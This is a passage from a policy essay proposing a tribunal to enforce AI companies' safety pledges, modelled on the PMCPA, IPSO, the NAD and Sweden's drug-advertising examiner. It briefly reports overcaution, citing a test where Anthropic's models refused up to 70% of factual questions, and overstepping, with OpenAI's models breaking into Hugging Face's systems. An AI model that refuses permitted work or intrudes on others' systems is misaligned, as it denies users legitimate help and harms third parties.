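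Two companies that have filed complaints against each other can agree to drop both. The NAD closed both complaints between the probiotic makers Reckitt and JB7 without deciding whether the claims were true, and its list doesn't include a reason. If two AI companies made such an agreement, the public could lose two rulings on safety, so the tribunal should be able to continue a case after the complainant drops it.

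Companies can share the risk by complaining through a trade association, because a respondent cannot easily retaliate against the whole group. Associations of bottled-water companies and of paper makers brought NAD cases that closed in 2025. But an AI industry association would struggle to bring a case against one of its own members.

### Criticism between AI companies

AI companies and their staff sometimes criticise competitors in public. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was irresponsible, though he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said these companies at least tested their models and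 documented the results.

These posts are evidence that fear of retaliation does not keep everyone quiet. But anyone could see that the report was missing, and Barak and Marks could argue that their own employers had done better. They were also speaking as individuals, so their posts do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic would have filed a formal complaint.

The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. So competitors can examine each other's models and publish unflattering results. But these two had agreed to do it together, which removed much of the risk of going first. They were also testing how the models behaved,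 rather than whether either company had kept its promises.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has gone much further by suing OpenAI, which responded with counterclaims. Rosie Campbell's testimony about the Indian test came from that lawsuit, so a rival's case can bring out evidence about conduct inside a company. But Musk had helped to found OpenAI and had a personal dispute with it, and few other competitors would have as strong a motive to sue.

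The tribunal would have to decide whether to treat complaints from a rival's employees as complaints from the rival. If it treated them that way and copied the PMCPA's rules, Barak and Marks would have needed their chief executives' signatures and had to wait for talks with xAI. It would be better to let employees file as individuals and require them to disclose where they work.

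## Letting the public and campaign groups complain

A researcher who complains to a tribunal about a rival AI company in his own name counts as a member of the public. The PMCPA's open rule would let him complain, but IPSO hears complaints under most of its code only from people directly affected by the alleged breach and groups that represent them.

The open rule suits AI safety pledges best, because IPSO's limits would exclude most of the outside readers who found six of the ten known cases. But judging by existing tribunals, an open rule attracts mainly specialists, and sometimes hardly anyone from outside the industry.

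### How IPSO limits complaints

Clause 1 of the Editors' Code covers accuracy. The other fifteen clauses cover matters such as privacy, harassment, discrimination and intrusion into grief, and someone not involved in the story cannot complain under them. The person in the story can appoint a relative, solicitor or friend to complain on their behalf.

The exception for significant inaccuracies is broad. Johnson writes that IPSO regularly investigates accuracy complaints from people with no personal connection to the story, on subjects from benefit payments to whether jackals are coming to the UK. Anyone can complain about a wrong statistic because it doesn't concern a particular person.

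If the alleged error concerns something a particular person said or did, IPSO also considers whether it can establish the truth without that person's involvement, and whether it would be right to publish a ruling about them without their consent. Such complaints can still succeed. Moseley's *Explaining third party complaints* describes one that IPSO upheld about the reporting of a scientist's views on climate change, although someone other than the scientist had complained.

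A representative group has to tell IPSO whom it represents and how, why the breach is significant, and how hearing the complaint would serve the public. The Fawcett Society and the WILDE Foundation, which campaign for women and girls, did this after The Sun published a comment piece about the Duchess of Sussex. The Duchess had not complained, but IPSO took up the groups' complaint of discrimination because it accepted that they represented women.

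Moseley, a complaints officer at IPSO, defends the limits on who may complain for several reasons. The person in the story may not want a case, and a published ruling could put them back in the news against their wishes. If they didn't take part, nobody could dispute the newspaper's account of what its reporter did.

The worry about privacy hardly applies to AI pledges, because a skipped safety test is not a story about a private person. The worry about evidence does apply, but excluding outsiders would not produce a better witness. A person harassed by a newspaper knows what happened and can complain herself, whereas the people who know about a skipped test mostly work for the company that skipped it.

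### A skipped test that has hurt nobody

Suppose an AI company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. It then releases one without running the test, and nobody is harmed. The table applies IPSO's wording to five people and organisations that might want to complain.

| Possible complainant | As a person directly affected | As a representative group |
|---|---|---|
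| Someone who uses the model | Probably not, since she runs the same risk as everyone else | No |
| A business that bought access because of the promise | Perhaps, since it paid for a tested model | No |
| An independent researcher who notices that the results are missing | No | No |
| A group that campaigns on AI safety | No | Unclear |
| An employee who had prepared the test | Perhaps, since the company cancelled her work | No |

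The PMCPA's rule would allow all five to complain. Under IPSO's rule, a paying customer and an employee are the most likely to qualify, and both have reasons to stay on good terms with the company. The researcher could not complain, despite having the skill to spot the gap and little to lose by reporting it.

If the rule counted anyone exposed to extra risk as directly affected, it would exclude no one in cases involving biological weapons, because everyone is exposed. Under a narrower definition, the tribunal might have to wait for an accident before it could hear a complaint. Hugging Face, for example, could have claimed to be directly affected in July 2026, but only after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems.

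It is unclear whether the campaign group could complain, because it would have to identify the people it represents. The Fawcett Society could name women, but a group worried about biological weapons would have to claim that it represents the public, or people whom a future attack might kill. IPSO seems to read its rule generously, since it let two groups complain on behalf of all women about an article on one woman. A tribunal that did the same might hear the AI group's complaint, but the group would first have to argue about whom it represents, which has no bearing on whether the company ran the test.

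IPSO's exception for inaccuracy would help only if the company had published something false. Anyone could complain about a system card that wrongly stated that the test had taken place, but if the company published no card, the researcher would have nothing to correct. A company that published nothing would therefore be safer from complaints than one that published a false report. For example, an outsider could not have complained about the missing report on GPT-4.1. It would also be hard to complain that the original promise was false, because the company may have meant it at the time.

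According to Moseley, IPSO still uses the complaints it turns away to inform its monitoring of the press and its guidance and training for publishers. An AI tribunal with a narrow rule on who may complain could also treat a researcher's rejected complaint as a tip, but the researcher would have no right to a ruling.

### Who complains under an open rule

Members of the public sent the PMCPA 54 complaints in 2025, about a fifth of all it received. Fourteen had nothing to do with a drug company, and only 12 of the other 40 went ahead. The table compares the public's complaints with those from other outsiders.

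| Complainant's own description | Complaints about drug companies | Went ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professional, verified by the PMCPA | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Health professional, unverified | 74 | 46 | 62% |
| Member of the public | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Other | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Not specified | 20 | 7 | 35% |

Professional knowledge probably explains much of the gap. A pharmacist can say which claim in a leaflet goes beyond the evidence, while a patient may know only that the leaflet looked too good to be true. Contact details may also explain some of it. The PMCPA verifies people by such things as a health service email address, so it can presumably ask those it has verified for more information.

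These figures don't list campaign groups separately. Even if these groups had brought every complaint in the "other" row that went ahead, they would account for only 5 of the 100 cases, though some may have filed as members of the public.

An open rule also brings in complaints that should go elsewhere. The 70 complaints in 2025 that did not concern a drug company were often about clinics, pharmacies or influencers promoting medicines. The PMCPA added a tool to its website to direct people to the right regulator, and only four such complaints arrived in the last quarter, down from an average of 22 a quarter earlier in the year. The PMCPA thinks tougher enforcement by other regulators may also have contributed to the drop. An AI tribunal would need something similar for people upset by a chatbot's answer who cannot point to a broken pledge.

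Open access costs money even at this modest scale. The PMCPA started 2025 with 155 open complaints, after years in which complaints grew in number and complexity. It cut that to 81 by the end of the year, partly by hiring more people to rule on them. This is a reason to fund an AI tribunal properly and to screen complaints firmly, since mass-produced complaints could make the load far heavier. It is a weaker reason to admit only organised groups, because that rule would have shut out the people who complained just once that year, and they made at least 125 of the PMCPA's 262 complaints.

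### Why the NAD had no consumer cases

As of September 2026, BBB National Programs still invites any company, consumer or non-governmental organisation to bring a challenge to the NAD. Its rules require a filing fee only for "competitive challenges" and excuse consumers from using the online portal that everyone else must use. But its 2025 annual report lists no consumer cases among the 143 that closed, and only three in the public interest.

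The count of three may overstate how many cases campaign groups brought. The report does not identify those cases, but their outcomes match three in its list. Trade bodies for bottled-water and cookware companies brought two of them against businesses selling alternatives to their members' products. Animal Partisan, an animal-protection group, brought the third, which challenged a claim about beef quality assurance. The group lost, because the NAD found the claim substantiated. If the match is right, campaign groups brought one of the 143 cases. No non-profit had a case pending at the end of the year.

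One of the report's charts shows 54 competitor cases, compared with 106 in the table, but it covers only the NAD's standard track. Adding the 32 fast-track and complex cases gives 86, which equals the table's 83 competitor cases, excluding follow-up checks, plus its three public-interest cases. Another chart shows two public-interest cases in 2024 and six in 2025, and neither figure matches the table's three. Counting every 2025 case from a trade body or campaign group, including one follow-up check, gives five. Even six would be only 4% of the cases.

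The figures cover closed cases, so they do not show whether consumers did not complain or the NAD declined their complaints, as its rules allow when a complaint does not justify the resources. Some consumers may also have prompted cases listed in the table as the NAD's own. According to BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, outsiders can suggest advertisements for the NAD to examine, and the NAD judges each suggestion by the criteria it uses for its own monitoring.

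The process also looks built for companies. The same guidance describes the NAD's three tracks as options for "competitor challenges", and a standard case takes four to six months. A shopper who has wasted $20 on a mouthwash has little reason to write an opening letter and then answer the manufacturer's lawyers. At IPSO, Moseley reports, most complainants are members of the public. Complaining to IPSO is also free, but many newspaper errors are easy for a reader to spot, and a correction may be all the reader wants.

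AI pledges are closer to drug advertising in this respect. Most users will never read a safety framework, so an AI tribunal that lets anyone complain should expect complaints mainly from researchers, journalists and watchdogs.

### What campaign groups add

A campaign group has made no safety pledges of its own, so an AI company cannot file a counter-complaint against it, as it could against a competitor. The group would still have to pay to prepare its case, but a complaint that a promised document is missing takes little preparation.

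Groups can also follow one pledge for a long time. The Midas Project questioned OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the group's founder argued that OpenAI's defence no longer fitted its newer models. Someone who had only complained in February would probably have missed the connection.

A few persistent people can create a lot of work for a tribunal. Four complainants brought 29 of the PMCPA's 262 complaints in 2025. Eight of those cases came from a single complaint against eight companies. A group tracking the Seoul commitments could similarly check all sixteen signatories against the same promise and, in a single complaint, name every company that had missed the deadline.

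Companies can reword their pledges, so anyone who wants to prove a breach needs a copy of the wording that was in force on the day it happened. Watchdogs that track pledges can supply this if they save dated copies. The tribunal should also keep its own register, so that a case does not depend on whether a small charity saved the right page.

A group can also present evidence from people who dare not complain themselves, as "The OpenAI Files" did in public. The NAD's rules could hinder this, because BBB National Programs bars complaints from "entities such as law firms representing an undisclosed third party", and a campaign group acting for an unnamed employee might well count as one. The rule has a sensible purpose, since without it a company could use a front group to complain about a competitor. An AI tribunal could address that by requiring groups to disclose their funders but not their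 sources.

### What limits campaign groups

Campaign groups depend on publicity, which the NAD restricts. The NAD may refuse or drop a case if a party tells outsiders that it has referred an advertisement. The parties must keep the proceedings confidential and may not issue a press release about the decision. The NAD publishes its own summary, and a party may direct people to the decision, but the full text is in a subscription archive. A group can still criticise the company in public, provided it does not mention the complaint.

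The NAD has this rule because advertisers take part voluntarily and might refuse if competitors used each complaint as advertising. An AI tribunal whose members had signed a contract could be less cautious. It could keep the company's documents confidential but let the group say that it had complained and what the tribunal decided.

Campaign groups might also have to answer evidence they cannot examine. At the NAD, an advertiser can submit trade secrets that the complainant sees only in summary. AI companies would surely want the same protection for unpublished test results, some of which could be dangerous to release. The tribunal could appoint an independent expert to read the full results, but it would have to pay for one.

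Money matters most if the group loses and wants to appeal. To appeal against an NAD decision, a complainant must first ask permission and pay $5,750, which is not refunded if permission is refused. If permission is granted in a standard case, the total rises to at least $31,050. But outsiders may not appeal even when it is free. At the PMCPA, where outsiders pay nothing, complainants of all kinds appealed in only one of the 119 cases from 2024, although 50 of those cases ended with no breach found. The companies complained about appealed in 13.

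Campaign groups also have good reasons to pick famous targets. Both of The Midas Project's accusations described earlier concern OpenAI, as does "The OpenAI Files". OpenAI may deserve the attention, but a complaint about a little-known developer would bring a group fewer readers and probably fewer donations. A tribunal that relied on campaign groups would therefore learn a lot about the best-known companies but could miss the same breaches at lesser-known ones.

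## Letting the tribunal open its own cases

A tribunal that checks every member's documents itself doesn't have to rely on campaigners to take an interest in the less famous companies. Sweden's drug industry tribunal found nearly half its cases this way, but its British counterpart had the same duty and hardly ever carried it out.

### Two tribunals with the same duty

Zetterqvist and colleagues compared the two systems over the years 2004 to 2012. They read both sets of rules, then counted complaints, complainants and rulings from the tribunals' own records. Two of the three researchers collected and coded the figures separately and settled any differences together. They also calculated what the penalties cost the companies and examined the cases the tribunals had treated as most serious.

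| 2004–2012 | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases that ended in a finding of breach | 597 | 536 |
| Complaints that began with monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Complaints from health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7.4%) |
| Complaints from other individuals | 192 (21%) | 34 (3.7%) |
| Serious rulings that began with monitoring | 0 of 110 | 44 of 101 |

The two British monitoring cases date from 2004 and 2006. The PMCPA's director also looked into 25 advertisements between 2006 and 2012 and settled each one informally with the company, but only one came after 2008. Adding these hardly changes the comparison.

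The most likely cause is a difference in what companies had to submit. Swedish companies had to deposit copies of their printed promotional material, mailings, internet advertisements and films with the Information Examiner, while British companies had to supply material only when the PMCPA asked for it. Swedish companies deposited 4,693 items in 2004 and 2,715 in 2012. Monitoring led to about 48 cases a year, so the examiner took up roughly 1% to 2% of the items.

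Deposit also shows how much material there was to check. In Sweden, breaches per deposited item rose by about 30% between 2004 and 2012, even though the number of cases in breach fell by 23%. The number of deposited items fell by 41% over the same period.

The comparison can't prove that deposit caused the difference. Sweden also had a physician whose job included monitoring, and the British medicines regulator was vetting some advertisements itself, which may have made the PMCPA's checks seem less necessary.

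It also doesn't show how many of the 430 cases would have stayed hidden without monitoring. British health professionals and other individuals filed 562 complaints, compared with 102 in Sweden, and the two tribunals found similar numbers of breaches. Perhaps Swedish doctors saw little point in complaining about advertisements that an examiner was already reading. On the other hand, Sweden has less than a sixth of the UK's population, so it may have caught a larger share of its breaches.

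The Swedish method was also poorly suited to finding improper hospitality, because an examiner who reads advertisements is unlikely to hear about it. None of Sweden's serious rulings cited its rules on gifts, hospitality and sponsorship. In the UK, 17 of the 100 serious cases involved the rules on meetings and hospitality, and 15 involved the conduct of sales representatives. In one UK case, Bayer followed a 75-minute meeting with a champagne reception and a gourmet dinner.

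### Having the power and not using it

The PMCPA is still responsible for arranging checks on advertising and meetings, but its *19 Scrutiny* says only that it "may" examine samples. A company has ten working days to hand over what the PMCPA asks for, and another ten to comment on a suspected breach. If it accepts the breach, it promises to stop, pays no charge and avoids a published report. If it disputes the breach and the person checking still sees a case, the matter becomes an ordinary complaint, which that person can't help decide.

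The PMCPA's breakdown of the cases that went ahead from 2023 to 2025 has no category for monitoring. Because an accepted breach produces no report, outsiders can't tell whether the PMCPA checks a lot of material or almost none. In August 2026 the PMCPA proposed to extend its checks to all kinds of "materials and activities", as part of a plan to become more proactive. That may help, but a lack of power was not the obvious problem in 2004–2012, when the PMCPA could already ask for advertisements and, from 2005, had an agreement with the government regulator to check them routinely.

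The drafter of AI rules should therefore write "must" instead of "may" and require companies to send documents without being asked. The tribunal should also publish breaches companies admit. Otherwise a company could skip a safety test, admit it when the tribunal noticed, and never have to tell the model's users.

A better argument for charging nothing when a company accepts a breach is that charging for every breach would give a tribunal a financial reason to find more. Charges usually provide most of the PMCPA's income.

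The tribunal also needs the power to request a single document without accusing a company of serious wrongdoing. IPSO can compel documents only in a standards investigation, and that rule would be far too strict for asking an AI company when it ran a particular test.

### How the NAD chooses its cases

The NAD has no deposit rule, so its staff look for suspect advertisements themselves. They can't pursue everything, and BBB National Programs lists six criteria for choosing. The NAD considers whether an advertisement:

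- targets a vulnerable group, such as children or the elderly
- exploits consumers' fears or misunderstandings
- falls into a gap in government enforcement
- raises a new issue for the advertising industry
- makes claims that consumers can't evaluate for themselves
- comes from an industry that seldom takes part in self-regulation.

An advertisement needs to meet only one of these.

BBB National Programs says monitoring accounted for about 20% of the NAD's cases in 2025, but the table in its annual report shows 34 of 143, or 24%. Excluding follow-up checks on earlier decisions, the share was 33 of 119, or 28%.

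The NAD decided 24 of those 33 cases without referring them to the government, and in all 24 the claims failed at least partly. The same was true of 60 of 65 competitors' complaints. The NAD's staff may have chosen their targets well, but the result would look the same if they were reluctant to clear an advertiser their own organisation had accused. The PMCPA's rule that the person who checks may not judge is a sensible precaution against such reluctance.

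The NAD already monitors some claims about AI. In one 2025 case, an advertiser claimed that its AI tool raised productivity. The NAD found that the supporting study showed only that people felt more productive, and recommended that the advertiser change the claim. That case concerned a product claim, but comparing a company's statement with its evidence is much the same work as comparing a system card with a safety framework.

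The NAD's criteria for choosing cases would be less useful to an AI tribunal. Almost every safety pledge is new, hard for consumers to evaluate and outside existing enforcement, so nearly all would qualify. The NAD has to choose because there are so many advertisements. An AI tribunal would cover a few dozen companies at most, so it could check every pledge on a schedule.

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which covers advertising of all kinds, handles the volume partly by monitoring advertisements automatically. It also gets help from a team at CAP, the committee responsible for the UK's advertising code. According to CAP's *Compliance Procedures*, the team enforces the ASA's rulings and acts against other advertisements in "clear-cut breach". It can ask the owners of advertising space to refuse them. CAP's member bodies neither see nor take part in individual cases.

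If a company misses its deadline for publishing a safety framework, the breach is just as clear-cut, and an AI tribunal could deal with it in days. The tribunal should save full hearings for disputes such as whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

### Press reports and broken undertakings

A tribunal can also open a case in response to a news report. The PMCPA's chief executive can do this, and can also act on a suspected breach of an undertaking, in which a company that has lost a case promises to stop the conduct at issue.

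In the UK, complaints in the name of the PMCPA's director led to 44 of the 110 serious rulings that Zetterqvist and colleagues counted, and none of the 44 began with monitoring. Such complaints usually followed press criticism, a company's own admission or a suspected breach of an undertaking. They made up at most about 13% of all complaints.

Part of the reason is that the PMCPA takes broken undertakings very seriously. Of the 33 British cases involving them, 25 counted as serious. Companies broke undertakings in Sweden too. Bayer advertised its impotence drug Levitra as fast-acting, which the official product description didn't allow, despite three successive rulings against it.

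Press criticism has since almost disappeared as a source of PMCPA cases. It led to one of the cases that went ahead in 2023 and none in the next two years. The PMCPA does not explain why, and journalists may have written fewer critical stories.

This power could be very useful for AI. After Kahn's article on OpenAI's Superalignment team, a tribunal could have asked OpenAI for its quarterly allocations of computing power without any of his six sources having to file a complaint. It could also make such a request after a tip from an insider.

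The tribunal should require a press report to identify both the pledge and the conduct that may have broken it, so that the company has a specific claim to answer. Because most such reports will probably concern famous companies, the tribunal can't rely on the news alone.

Undertakings need regular checks because the original complainant may lose interest. At the NAD, 23 of the 24 follow-up checks in 2025 were on cases brought by competitors, who have a reason to keep watching. A researcher who wins a case against an AI company may have a different job a year later. The tribunal should therefore treat each undertaking as a new pledge and check compliance itself.

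The PRCA, a trade body for public relations, may bring a complaint itself and may continue one after the complainant withdraws it. An AI tribunal would need both powers if two companies agreed to drop their cases against each other.

### Getting companies to report themselves

Companies reported themselves in nine of the cases that went ahead at the PMCPA in 2023, four in 2024 and four in 2025. The PMCPA added a sentence to its rules in 2024 encouraging companies to report themselves, but the number did not rise in 2025.

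An earlier version of the charging rules, PMCPA's *16 Code of Practice Levy and Charges*, also included the half-price discount for companies that reported themselves. The PMCPA's summary of its 2024 changes does not mention removing this discount, but its current page on charges does not mention the discount.

Since 2024, a company has also been able to pay half under a shorter procedure for cases with undisputed facts. As Covington's *New ABPI Code and PMCPA Constitution and Procedure Published* (2024) explains, the company must accept the breach and promise in writing to stop, and the PMCPA must confirm that there is no systemic problem. The procedure is open both to companies that report themselves and to those reported by someone else. Five of the complaints from 2025 went through it, fewer than the PMCPA had expected.

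A 50% discount for companies that report themselves is a weak incentive when the tribunal is unlikely to discover the breach. Let F be the full charge, d the discount, and p the chance that the tribunal would otherwise find out. Reporting costs (1 − d)F, and staying silent costs pF on average, so reporting is cheaper only if p is greater than 1 − d. With a 50% discount, a company would expect to save money by reporting only if it thought it was more likely than not to be caught.

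Suppose a member of the trade association has broken the code in four ways, each carrying a £5,000 charge, and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being caught. If it reports itself, it pays half the total, which is £10,000. If it stays silent, it can expect to pay £4,000 on average, or £2,000 if it could still use the shorter procedure after being caught.

These sums can't matter much to a drug company. Zetterqvist and colleagues put all British penalties in 2009–2012 at about 0.005% of the industry's sales. The companies that came forward probably had other reasons, such as fear that an employee or a rival would speak first. The discount also doesn't reduce bad publicity, which the PMCPA has described as its main sanction.

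An AI tribunal could charge nothing for a prompt self-report and much more for a breach the company knowingly hid. If it instead kept the half-price rule, and a hidden breach had a one-in-five chance of discovery, self-reporting would cost less on average only if the charge for a hidden breach were more than two and a half times the normal charge. The discount should end once the tribunal asks about a breach, or companies would wait to be asked before confessing.

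Monitoring makes self-reporting more attractive because a company that stays silent is more likely to be caught. If a company knows the tribunal will look for its safety report on release day, it has little reason to hide that the report will be late.

### A monitoring routine for AI pledges

An AI tribunal could adapt the Swedish method in five steps:

1. List every pledge word for word, with the company's name and the date or event that makes it due.
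2. Require the company to deposit a document showing that it has kept the pledge.
3. Compare the document's date and contents with the pledge.
4. Write to the company about any gap and allow ten working days for a reply.
5. Open a case if the reply does not settle the matter, and have different people judge it.

The first step would expose vague pledges before anyone breaks them. In July 2023, a tribunal listing OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power would have asked the company for a formula for calculating that share. If OpenAI had refused, the tribunal could have published the refusal.

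Some pledges are due on a fixed date. For example, the tribunal could have checked for all sixteen Seoul signatories' safety frameworks on the same day. Other pledges become due when something happens, such as the release of a model or a finding that it is dangerous. For these, the company must also notify the tribunal when that happens. Notices of public releases aren't enough, because some of the safeguards in OpenAI's framework depend on internal use.

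Google's delay with the Gemini 2.5 Pro report shows how the timing could work. The tribunal would have received notice of the release in late March 2025, found no safety report and written to Google the next day. Google's answer would have been due about a week before it published its short report. A company that thinks it owes no report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, should have to file its reasons on release day. The tribunal could then settle the dispute while people were starting to use the model.

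The tribunal should acknowledge documents but not approve them, because it would find it awkward to uphold a complaint about a system card it had approved. The PMCPA avoids this problem by refusing to approve anything. Sweden's examiner, by contrast, vetted some material in advance, including drug companies' websites for the public, and Zetterqvist and colleagues favour more vetting.

| Pledge | Document to deposit | Breach the check could catch | Breach it would miss |
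|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | The framework | The document is missing, late or incomplete | The company ignores its own framework |
| Publish a safety report with each major model | The system card, on release day | The card is missing, late or too thin | The card describes the tests wrongly |
| Test each model before release | A dated list of tests and the version tested | A promised test is absent or came after release | Nobody ran a test on the list, or they ran it carelessly |
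| Add safeguards or halt development at a set level of risk | A risk assessment of every model, including those in internal use | A required safeguard is absent | The company rates a dangerous model too low |
| Give safety research a share of computing power | Quarterly figures | The share is too small | The company counts other work as safety research |
| Restrict access to model weights | A quarterly list of jobs with access | People have access that their jobs don't require | Someone with permission copies the weights |

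The first two rows cover documents that companies already promise to publish, so outside readers could find most of these breaches too. The tribunal would find them faster and would check every company. The other rows cover records that outsiders never see, so compulsory deposit could help most there. Some of these records would be too sensitive to publish. The tribunal could keep them confidential and announce only that it had received them, and when.

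The weakness is that the company writes the records. In Sweden, the examiner could read the same advertisement that doctors saw, and the advertisement was itself the possible breach. A list of safety tests is only the company's account of what it did, so checking it would take someone with access to the company's systems, such as an outside auditor or an embedded evaluator.

The records would still be useful. A company that has signed a statement saying its safety team received 20% of its computing power can no longer argue that it has three years left to provide that share. If the statement is false, an employee can disprove it with a single spreadsheet. The person who has to sign may well ask questions about the claim before signing.

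Some breaches would still leave no document to deposit. A manager can press a tester to finish early without putting it in writing, and a company can avoid a duty to halt development by never assessing the model that would trigger it. The tribunal could notice the missing assessment only if it knew the model existed.

The tribunal would also lack an independent document to check against. About half of Sweden's serious cases cited the clause that ties advertising to a drug's approval and to the official product description approved by a government agency. An AI company writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, so it should have to deposit every new version before it takes effect.

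The workload looks manageable. If each of the sixteen Seoul signatories released ten models a year and deposited three documents per model, the tribunal would receive 480 documents a year. Sweden's examiner received 2,715 items in 2012, although a system card takes much longer to read than an advertisement.

A bigger risk is that the tribunal stops checking pledges and nobody notices. Researchers had to compare nine years of records from two countries to show how little monitoring the PMCPA had done in the UK. An AI tribunal should publish a quarterly list of the pledges it has checked, including those that companies kept.

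## What insiders have brought to existing tribunals

An employee who knows her company's records are false can tell a tribunal, but few employees complain to the existing ones. Those who do can report instructions given inside the company, which outsiders almost never hear about.

The best evidence comes from drug marketing. A company may promote a medicine only for the diseases, patients and doses that a regulator has approved. Doctors may prescribe it for other (off-label) uses, so a company can increase sales by quietly encouraging them to. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) compared how off-label promotion came to light in the UK and the United States.

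### Off-label promotion in two countries

For the UK, the researchers searched the PMCPA's rulings from 2003 to 2012 for breaches of the clause requiring promotion to be consistent with a drug's approval. Two of them independently checked which cases involved off-label promotion. That left 74 cases, involving 43 companies and 65 drugs.

The US data came from 41 complaints that Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011) had already analysed in *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*. They were filed under the False Claims Act, which forbids submitting false claims to the government for payment. A private person who notices a violation can file a sealed complaint in a federal court. The Department of Justice investigates and may take over the case, and Kesselheim and colleagues included only cases that it had joined. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 were sales representatives,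 11 managers and five doctors from outside the companies.

Vilhelmsson and colleagues sorted the British cases into the categories that Kesselheim and colleagues had used. A case can appear in more than one row.

| Whom the promotion targeted or involved | UK rulings | US complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other prescribers | 72 of 74 (97%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| The company's own staff | 2 of 74 (3%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |
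| Insurers and other payers | 2 of 74 (3%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Consumers | 3 of 74 (4%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Of the 72 British cases about prescribers, 70 (97%) involved printed material, such as journal advertisements, letters and the leaflets that sales representatives leave behind. Only 11 involved face-to-face promotion, and in seven of those the promotion took place at stands at medical gatherings, where any visitor could see it.

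Rival companies brought 42 of the 74 cases, health professionals brought 16, and company staff brought three. Nine were in the name of the PMCPA's director, mostly after companies had reported themselves or broken undertakings.

The American complaints contain much more about the companies' internal practices. Of the 37 that described these practices, 27 mentioned meetings or seminars about off-label marketing, and 15 described pay or other incentives tied to it. One whistleblower said their company had set sales targets that representatives could reach only by selling the drug for unapproved uses.

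In 25 complaints, whistleblowers also described efforts to hide the marketing, and 12 of those described direct orders to conceal it, for example by removing every mention of it from internal reports. If an AI tribunal relied on company documents, and managers had removed damaging results from the testing records before depositing them, the tribunal would find nothing wrong until someone who had seen the originals came forward.

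### The same drug in both countries

Six drugs appear in both sets for the same off-label use. One is Risperdal, an antipsychotic made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen. In 2007 the PMCPA ruled on a single Risperdal advertisement and imposed a charge of £2,500. The advertisement showed a lone female figure in a playground, walking away from a trail of objects that included a doll and a wedding veil, with the words "prescribe early". The PMCPA concluded this implied a young patient, although according to the official product description, nobody had studied the drug in people under 18.

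In the United States, the allegations covered 1999 to 2005. Janssen allegedly made it a business goal to protect and increase Risperdal's share of the market for children and adolescents, knowing that the drug carried risks for them, including hormonal disturbances. It allegedly paid doctors to give talks and told them to prescribe more Risperdal if they wanted the payments. Johnson & Johnson settled in 2013 for $2.2 billion, though the case also covered promotion for elderly people with dementia and people with mental disabilities.

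A British doctor could judge the picture of the playground but couldn't have known about a business goal. The British and American cases don't describe the same campaign, though. The advertisement appeared after the period covered by the American allegations, and Vilhelmsson and colleagues found no evidence that Janssen had paid British doctors in the same way. The Risperdal cases therefore show how little an outsider's complaint may contain, but they don't prove that the PMCPA missed a hidden campaign in the UK.

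The British and American cases differed in a similar way for Seretide, GlaxoSmithKline's drug for lung disease, sold in the United States as Advair. The British case concerned an advertisement and a sales leaflet that left out the limits on which patients the drug was for. The American allegations were that the company had trained its representatives to lie about treatment guidelines and given them buttons to wear with a slogan encouraging wider use.

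Outsiders sometimes catch covert marketing if it reaches them directly. In 2009 a market research agency sent British doctors a survey and a cheque for £35. Six of the 22 questions were about injecting botulinum toxin for headache or migraine, which were then unapproved uses, and the PMCPA found that the survey would stimulate interest in using Allergan's Botox for these conditions. But the doctors could not have seen an internal plan like the one American prosecutors described, in which Allergan would increase sales of Botox for headache by persuading doctors that an approved condition was underdiagnosed.

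### Other explanations for the gap

Vilhelmsson and colleagues suggest that the PMCPA mostly saw visible promotion because most of its complainants were outsiders. Several other reasons are possible, and some of them explain part of the table.

Different laws and health systems probably explain much of the gap in the last two rows. European law bans advertising prescription drugs to the public, so companies have fewer ways to reach consumers. American doctors must certify to insurers that a prescription was necessary, which gives companies a reason to coach them on billing. But drug companies in both countries employ sales representatives and can tell them what to say, so different laws and health systems hardly explain the gap for practices involving staff.

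The PMCPA had found a breach in every British case, whereas the American complaints were allegations that whistleblowers had usually written with a lawyer's help. Sixteen of the 18 American lawsuits had settled by the time of the analysis, but a settlement does not confirm every detail of a complaint. The British set would leave out any insider who told the PMCPA about a secret campaign and failed to prove it.

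There can't have been many such people, though. Zetterqvist and colleagues found that only 45 of the 933 complaints the PMCPA received between 2004 and 2012, including those that failed, came from current and former industry employees. Even if all 45 had concerned internal practices, they would have made up less than 5% of the total.

State investigation is a more serious alternative explanation. The Department of Justice can demand documents, interview witnesses and sometimes obtain search warrants, while the PMCPA relies mostly on what the two sides send in. These powers must have added a lot to the American record on drugs such as Risperdal. They explain less of the 90% figure, because Kesselheim and colleagues coded the whistleblowers' complaints, not the department's findings. Investigations may still have influenced that figure, since whistleblowers can amend a complaint during an investigation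 and the department chose which cases to join.

Money is one reason American insiders came forward. The False Claims Act offers whistleblowers financial rewards, while British law gives them some protection but no reward. A tribunal that lets staff complain but offers them nothing in return is unlikely to attract as many insiders as the American law does.

It is fairer to compare insiders with outsiders in the same country, where both have the same laws and tribunal. In the UK, two of the three cases that staff brought concerned internal practices, and none of the other 71 did. If those two cases had been spread at random among all 74, the chance that staff brought both would be about 1 in 900. In the United States, Kesselheim and colleagues found four complaints that did not mention internal practices. Outsiders alone had filed two of them, although outside doctors made up only five of the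 55 whistleblowers.

These numbers are tiny, and it's unsurprising that staff are the ones who report instructions given to staff. But the numbers support the explanation that Vilhelmsson and colleagues prefer, and differences between the two countries can't account for them.

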